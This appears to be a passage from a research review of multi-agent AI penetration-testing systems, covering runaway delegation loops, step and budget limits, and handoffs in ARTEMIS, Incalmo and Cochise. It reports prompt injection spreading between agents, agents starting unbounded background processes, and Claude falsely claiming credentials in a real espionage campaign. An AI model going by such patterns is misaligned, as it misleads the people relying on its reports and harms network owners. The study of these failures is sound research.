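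An evaluator can keep a loop going by rejecting every result. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes loops induced on purpose to waste the money of scammers who use language models. In one loop, an auditor in a team with a supervisor and workers kept rejecting the result, and each rejection set off another round of delegation, rewriting and checking. Fifty rounds took 200 model calls and 866,520 tokens. A single agent that kept criticising and rewriting its own work used about 7,000 tokens in its first five rounds but 1.33 million over 50 rounds, because its history grew until every call filled the context window. An evaluator in a penetration test may be just as hard to satisfy if its objections don't explain what would count as success. Bouchari and colleagues prevented endless loops by allowing at most three rejections per action.

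Agents that can create other agents may also never finish. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing long contexts, points out that an agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt. If every subagent does the same, no agent ever does any work. If each agent instead starts two more, there are 2,047 agents in total by the tenth level below the first. At 10,000 tokens for each agent's opening call, they use more than 20 million tokens before any of them runs a tool.

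### Reported cases of runaway agents

The best-known loop from 2025 and 2026 involves a four-agent market-research system. According to PolicyLayer's attack database, a Verifier agent kept requesting more analysis, and an Analyzer agent kept supplying it. Weekly spending reportedly rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240, then $18,400, and the operators shut the system down at $47,000, after 264 hours.

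The details are doubtful. PolicyLayer notes that the first-person accounts seem to share one original author. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since 264 hours is only 11 days and the spending rose over at least four weeks. The loop could have started late in that period, but that would not explain the earlier increases.

In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a user on the forum of the programming tool Cursor reports that an agent used more than 100 million tokens in an endless search before the user stopped it. This too is a single unverified account. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers firmer evidence. Researchers deployed agents with access to email, chat and files, and the agents fell into conversations that kept consuming resources. The agents also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending. A limit on model calls would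 not stop such a process. In a penetration test, the process could be a scan that keeps running against the client's network after the agents have finished.

None of these cases concerns penetration testing, and there is no known public account from 2025 or 2026 of runaway delegation in a live penetration test. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because clients and testing companies rarely publish their logs. The closest examples come from laboratory tests, where limits ended the runs. Sub-agent-autopt kept repeating tasks, and the Supervisor that Lovelace and colleagues tested on Enigma kept dividing up the same two services.

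### Step caps and depth limits

The simplest safeguard is a cap on steps. vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, an open-source penetration-testing system with a team of specialist agents, allows its main agents 100 tool calls each by default. Supporting agents, such as the planner and the searcher, get 20. As an agent nears its limit, another agent guides it to finish properly.

A cap on rounds can also stop an attack that is about to succeed. Peng and colleagues describe a run of CTFSOLVER with Gemini 3.1 Pro in which a worker found the flaw and the right place to attack, then reached its limit of 30 rounds. With this model, CTFSOLVER solved no hard challenges, while XBow-Competition solved three hard runs. The frameworks differ in other ways, but after reading the logs, the researchers also identified the limit as a likely reason for the gap.

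Coordination can also use up steps. In one test by Lovelace and colleagues, an Executor with few turns left spent some of them looking up entries in the shared database and ended one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then restricted lookups to the Supervisor.

Where a program counts rounds matters as much as how many it allows. Common toolkits such as LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI offer limits, but Hou and colleagues found that developers omit them, set them ineffectively or place them outside the loop. If a program caps a specialist at 15 rounds, a manager can still start the specialist again with a new count, so the program also has to count the manager's assignments.

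A depth limit caps the number of levels of subagents below the first agent. It ends a chain of identical delegations but allows any number of subagents at each level. If each agent starts 20 subagents, a system limited to two levels can still start 420 in total. A low limit also rules out useful nesting, such as one agent for a network, one for each host and one for each service on that host.

*LCM* replaces the depth limit with a rule that every nested delegation must hand over strictly less than the delegating agent's own task. It reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation and argues that delegation must eventually end because tasks cannot keep shrinking forever. That holds only if there is a smallest task, and a task described in prose can be divided almost without limit, from a server to its login page, then to one field on that page, then to one kind of input. The Supervisor on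 Enigma divided its work similarly, but it assigned the tasks itself instead of nesting them. The *LCM* rule also exempts parallel tasks, so it would not have limited their number.

### Shared budgets

Strix, an open-source penetration-testing tool whose root agent creates specialised subagents, lets the user set one spending limit in dollars for the whole test, shared by all agents. In unattended runs, subagents stop at 90% of the limit, which leaves the last 10% for the root agent to finish and write the report. Strix warns all agents as they approach their stopping points.

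Strix can exceed its spending limit because it checks spending only after each response arrives. If ten subagents each have a 50-cent call in progress when the total crosses the limit, the test can overshoot by up to $5. Strix also estimates costs from token counts and prices, and may undercount when a provider does not publish its prices. Its documentation describes no separate allowance for each subagent, so one stuck in a loop can spend money the others need.

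*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) prevents this by giving each subtask its own token budget. The designer fixes a graph of permitted subtasks before the run. Agents can change their plans within a subtask, but they cannot create new subtasks with their own budgets. The system also estimates the tokens for each call before sending it, so it can refuse a call that would exceed the budget.

A fixed graph suits an office process whose steps are known in advance. In a penetration test, the most valuable subtasks often appear only when an agent finds a new host or password. A team with a fixed graph would have to fit those subtasks into existing accounts or ask a person to approve a new graph. That person could also check that the new host is within the permitted scope.

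Money and tokens don't fully measure what a loop can do. One inexpensive model call can start a tool that sends thousands of login attempts, which may lock accounts or overload a server. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore limits the number, duration and output size of tool calls separately from tokens. A client may care more about a limit on requests to each host than about the tester's bill.

### Duplicate-task checks

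Caps and budgets end a loop only after it reaches the limit. A duplicate-task check is meant to end it sooner by comparing each new action with earlier ones. PentAGI has an optional monitor that brings in an adviser after five identical tool calls or ten calls in total. The adviser judges whether the agent is making progress and suggests another approach.

In the developers' own tests with a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, this monitoring and advance planning doubled the quality of the results but took two to three times the tokens and time. vxcontrol leaves both features off by default and recommends them mainly for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. A stronger model would gain less from the advice and still need most of the extra tokens and time.

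Exact comparison also misses loops in which the wording changes, as it did when Lovelace and colleagues checked the Supervisor's tasks on Enigma. A language model could compare the tasks by meaning, but it would sometimes block a necessary repeat, such as a second port scan after the team has gained a new login.

Strix can use a separate, cheaper model to judge whether a finding duplicates one already reported. This keeps the report short, but by then an agent has already repeated the work. To save tokens and avoid repeating tests on the target, the system has to compare each task with a record of both failed and successful attempts before the manager assigns it.

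## Evidence from multi-host networks and live operations

On a network, a record of earlier attempts has to cover every machine, whereas for a single web application it can be a short list. A password in the record may become useful only hours later, on a different host. According to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026), taking over a company's Windows network typically requires three to seven techniques in sequence, each using a credential, permission or login ticket that the previous one produced. If different agents carry out these steps, each must hand off what it obtained to the next.

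### What additional hosts change

In a Windows domain, where a group of machines shares user accounts, failed logins on different machines count against the same account. If an account locks after four failures, two specialist agents that each guess wrong twice on different servers will lock it, although neither reached the limit alone. Five passwords and 20 machines allow 100 combinations, so the team needs a shared record of attempts for each account as well as for each host.

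The result of a scan also depends on where it runs, since firewalls hide some services from outside. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that failed on three of 40 test networks. All three required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the planner did not seem to account for the fact that the results could differ. An agent that reports a scan as complete in a handoff therefore has to name the machine that ran it.

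Some of the difficulty of multi-host tasks arises even when one agent does all the work and no information can be lost in a handoff. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested single agents on 65 tasks that required lasting access to several hosts. Agents using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro each carried out installation steps on at least one host in 67.7% of the tasks, but their performance across several hosts differed considerably.

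### Incalmo's planner and its record of the network

Singer and colleagues built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, some modelled on real breaches. Each system had five runs per network, with 75 minutes per run. A system succeeded on a network if at least one run reached a critical asset, such as a sensitive database or a key server.

In Incalmo, a language model plans the test but runs no commands. It chooses among five kinds of task: scanning, moving to another host, raising privileges, searching a host for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs carry out these tasks, and their results go into a database outside the model's context. The model can query this database. Another service works out which routes lead to a given host, and a third maintains the connections to hosts already under control.

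In a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, a search of one web server found a login for the databases. The planner then ordered moves to the databases, and the program for that task used the login. Here the credentials reached the step that needed them, in much the same situation as in the invented laboratory test.

| Version | Successful networks |
|---|---|
| Full Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
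| One model with a command line and an expert's prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo with 19 low-level tasks instead of the five high-level ones | 0 of 10, with each of ten models |
| Incalmo whose planner cannot query the database or the routes | 1 to 5 fewer of 10 than the full system, depending on the model |
| Incalmo with language models carrying out all five kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

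The ready-made programs must account for much of the gap between 37 and 3, since Incalmo failed everywhere without its high-level tasks. The single model also had problems that better memory alone would not solve. In tests of three models on ten of the networks, 47% to 90% of the tasks were irrelevant to a successful attack. But the context did fill up. On one network, 108 commands left 54,000 tokens of history, including one output with more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

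The version whose planner could not query the database is more informative about handoffs, because the programs still used the database and only the planner lost access to it. This version succeeded on one to five fewer networks, which suggests that a planner needs a way to look up older findings. But Singer and colleagues also removed access to the suggested routes, and these may have helped by doing some of the planner's reasoning.

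The planner did not always use its access. In one run with a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, Incalmo took over all 15 outward-facing web servers twice, which took 35 extra minutes. In many other runs, the planner never made a query that would have shown it more routes to explore. The full system reached every critical asset on only nine of the 40 networks.

Standard Incalmo contains only one language-model agent, so its 37 successes are weak evidence about how teams of such agents perform. The all-model version in the last row of the table is closer to a team, and it failed on all three networks. With a language model in just one of the five roles, Incalmo could still succeed on all three, depending on the role. The all-model version may have failed because its agents executed tasks badly, because they reported badly to the planner, or because the limit of ten interactions per task was too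 tight.

### What Cochise's planner and executor exchange

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested a system with two separate language-model agents. They ran the first version of Cochise on GOAD, the Windows network where the single agent PentestGPT v2 later took over four of five hosts. OpenAI's o1 planned the test and GPT-4o carried out the tasks. Over six two-hour runs, Cochise averaged 1.8 user accounts taken over and 6.5 promising leads left unexplored per run.

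Executors sent the planner far more information than they received from it. After each task, the executor returned a summary and every command with its output. The planner used these to update its task tree, then gave a new executor one task and any context it selected as relevant, with no other information about the test.

Information was lost in the planner's instructions to executors, so better reports to the planner would not have helped. In a typical case, an executor captured a password hash, a scrambled form of a password, and the planner added the result to its tree. The planner then ordered the next executor to crack the hash but left the hash out of the instructions. That executor would search the attacking machine for a stored copy or capture the hash again. If it succeeded, it had duplicated work, and if it did not, the task failed.

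This is one of the clearest published cases of information loss at a handoff in a penetration test, because the logs show what the planner knew and what it passed on. Happe and Cito do not count such cases, so the share of failures due to them is unknown. They considered letting executors consult a store of facts, but worried that this would complicate parallel work and make it harder to resume a test from a saved plan.

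Executors also lost what they had learned about their tools. Nearly 36% of commands, about 75 per run, were invalid. An executor could often correct a command after reading the error message, but the next executor started without that knowledge and could make the same mistake. The paper does not report how many of the 75 were repeated mistakes.

In every run, Cochise's planner also got stuck on at least one line of attack, typically reissuing the same task more than five times in a row. The planner in sub-agent-autopt had a similar problem because it received too little information about each failure. Cochise's planner received the complete output, so full reports are not enough to prevent such loops. Happe and Cito point out that professional testers also get stuck this way.

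Planning took up much of the time and nearly all of the cost. On average, o1 needed 56 seconds to update the plan and 33 seconds to choose the next task, which over 45 rounds adds up to about 67 minutes of a two-hour run. The planner accounted for 94% of the cost. Its input made up 24% of the total cost, and its output made up most of the rest, including the growing task tree, which it wrote out again each round. Shorter reports from the executor would therefore have directly saved less than a quarter of the cost. A single agent would also have to plan, so not all of this time and cost is coordination overhead.

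The 2026 version has a shared store of findings and compromised accounts that both agents can write to. The planner queries it before choosing a task and otherwise receives only a summary of the last task. Happe and Cito report an average of 37.8 compromised accounts per hour with Claude Opus 4.7 and 15.8 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 0.9 in the first study. The newer models probably explain most of this increase, and the same system has not been tested without the store.

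Discarding each executor also helps by removing confused reasoning and outdated observations that could mislead the next one. But it cannot undo what the executor did to the network, such as locking an account.

dos Santos tested a much larger team on GOAD. NeuroSploit has 22 specialists for Windows networks and seven further agents that manage attacks with several stages. It covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques under study, whereas Claude Opus models with only a command line covered 21% to 54%. But each specialist came with instructions for particular weaknesses, many of which GOAD contains by design, so a single agent with the same checklist might have done as well. The results are also one independent researcher's account of a comparison that changed many things at once.

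In NeuroSploit, an agent that has cracked a password must log in with it before the attack can move to the next stage, so the next agent receives a tested credential. This rule would be useful in any team.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

Peng and colleagues caution that existing multi-host test networks are too small, simple and static to support general conclusions about large company networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested agents and ten professionals on a live university computer science network with about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Each professional worked for up to ten hours. The researchers ran two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, and six other agents: Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo and two versions of the single-agent system CyAgent.

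ARTEMIS begins by writing a long to-do list. A supervisor works through it by starting any number of subagents, which are modified copies of Codex. It can read a subagent's log, send it a follow-up question or stop it, so it does not have to rely on a final summary. A separate module writes each subagent's instructions, including suitable tools and the permitted scope, without filling the supervisor's context. If the supervisor decides it is finished while time remains, the program summarises the session, clears the context and starts a new one.

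| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | up to 10 hours |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 10 hours |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 10 hours |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | under 2 hours |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | under 2 hours |

The score adds up the difficulty and seriousness of the valid findings. The better version of ARTEMIS had the second-highest score of all participants, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

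Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 emulated networks, stalled during reconnaissance on this one and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to Incalmo's rigid task graph, but the model may also have contributed. They ran Incalmo with GPT-5, which Incalmo's designers had been unable to evaluate because the provider's safeguards blocked attacks.

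A published log excerpt from ARTEMIS shows a successful handoff. One subagent's scan found a directory server, which lists users and machines, and the supervisor immediately planned new subagents to examine it. ARTEMIS then found that the server allowed anonymous access. One of the strongest professionals had noted a directory server to examine later but never returned to it.

The same haste could also be harmful. On a device for controlling Windows machines remotely, ARTEMIS reported minor configuration flaws and moved on. It missed a way to take over the machines that 80% of the professionals found. Lin and colleagues attribute the miss partly to ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces, so better coordination alone might not have prevented it.

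ARTEMIS ran up to eight subagents at once but averaged only 2.82. Its subagents cost the most, followed by the supervisor and the module that checks reports, whereas in the first Cochise the planner accounted for almost all of the cost. A full 16-hour ARTEMIS run cost $291 with GPT-5 and $944 with several models, though Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours.

### Duplicate reports and false logins

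Before ARTEMIS submits a report, its triage module checks whether the flaw is plausible, within scope and new. It then tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity. If the report fails the initial check or the module cannot reproduce the flaw, the module returns the report to the supervisor with an explanation.

Of the 22 final reports left after the triage module's review, six were invalid and one was a duplicate. The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which only one was invalid and one was a duplicate. Lin and colleagues do not report how many submissions the triage module rejected, so readers can't tell how much worse the results would have been without it.

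ARTEMIS's duplicate report described openly readable file shares on 18 hosts, while another of its reports described 14 such shares. The different counts and wording may have hidden the overlap. Three of the invalid reports concerned the same type of web application, possibly on the same machine, but the published list omits the addresses.

Two of the six invalid reports claimed access through default or reused credentials. In one false login, ARTEMIS tried default credentials and received a reply with a success code, but the reply only returned it to the login page. Repeating the attempt would produce the same reply, so a triage module that misread it the same way would confirm the mistake. Requesting a page that only a logged-in user can open would be a better test.

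False reports do not reduce the score. A client would have had to check all 22 reports to find the 15 valid ones, and a supervisor that accepted a falsely reported login could have sent more subagents to use it.

### Why the live test cannot isolate coordination

In the test, a supervisor and its subagents produced valid findings over ten hours on a network 160 times the size of the largest one in the Incalmo study, which is evidence that no small benchmark can provide. It is much harder to determine what the division of work contributed.

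Codex is the most natural comparison for ARTEMIS, whose subagents are modified copies of it. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS made six valid findings and Codex four, but ARTEMIS ran at least 30 times as long. Thirty fresh runs of Codex, with duplicate findings removed afterwards, would take a similar amount of time and need no supervisor. This approach could be a strong competitor to ARTEMIS, since David and Gervais's three independent agents did well without exchanging messages. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9% with the same model, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

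The two versions of ARTEMIS used different models for both the supervisor and the subagents, and each ran once. If the number of valid findings varies like a count of random events, the difference between 9 and 6 has a standard error of √(9 + 6), or about 3.9. An average difference of three would reach two standard errors after seven runs of each version. At $291 per run for one version and $944 for the other, those 14 runs would cost about $8,650. Supervision is a larger obstacle, because a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them. Doing that for 14 runs of 16 hours would take 224 hours.

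The network would also change over those runs. University staff worked with the researchers to repair the flaws, and users and administrators keep changing their machines. Nobody can restore 8,000 live hosts to an earlier state before each run.

Nobody knows how many flaws the network contained. The professionals found 49 distinct ones, most of which were each found by only one or two people, so many more probably remained. If a subagent noticed a flaw and the supervisor ignored its report, the score would be the same as if no agent had found it. Reviewers could detect such losses by comparing the subagents' logs with the supervisor's notes, but the study includes no count of them. Lin and colleagues leave comparisons of architectures, and replicas of the network for repeated tests, to future work.

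### Accounts from practice

Companies that use agents in their own work can describe problems that a short experiment would miss, but they rarely publish measurements. Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes the security company's own system, in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists and never tests anything itself. Rapid7 found that an agent given a whole target produced shallow, scattered results, so it now divides the target into components. Each component goes through enumeration, code review, testing and reporting, and new findings can send it back to an earlier stage.

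This division keeps many handoffs within one component, where the relevant context is small. It helps less when a credential from one component gives access to another, and Rapid7 says little about how its agents share such a credential. A human tester approves every test that interacts with the running target and can stop a repeated or misdirected task, so good results would not show how well the agents coordinate by themselves.

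Rapid7 also warns that malicious instructions can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. A handoff that passes on information verbatim can therefore cause harm, for example if a specialist agent copies instructions from a hostile web page into its report and the next agent follows them.

Written records can also expose credentials to an opponent. In exercises described by *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents saved their findings in a separate file for each host. In one exercise, an attacking agent read the defending agent's instructions on a machine they both used. The instructions contained administrator credentials, which the attacker used to get around the defences. A penetration-testing team's credential list would be just as useful to an intruder, so agents need to share state without leaving it open to everyone on the same machine.

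Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign describes agents in a real attack. According to the company, the attackers' software divided the operation into small tasks for Claude subagents, while people approved the most important steps. The software recorded services and credentials so that work could resume in a later session without anyone reconstructing the earlier findings. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not say how often this happened or publish the logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether a subagent invented a credential, misread a login as successful, or passed on a real password without the name of the machine that accepted it.
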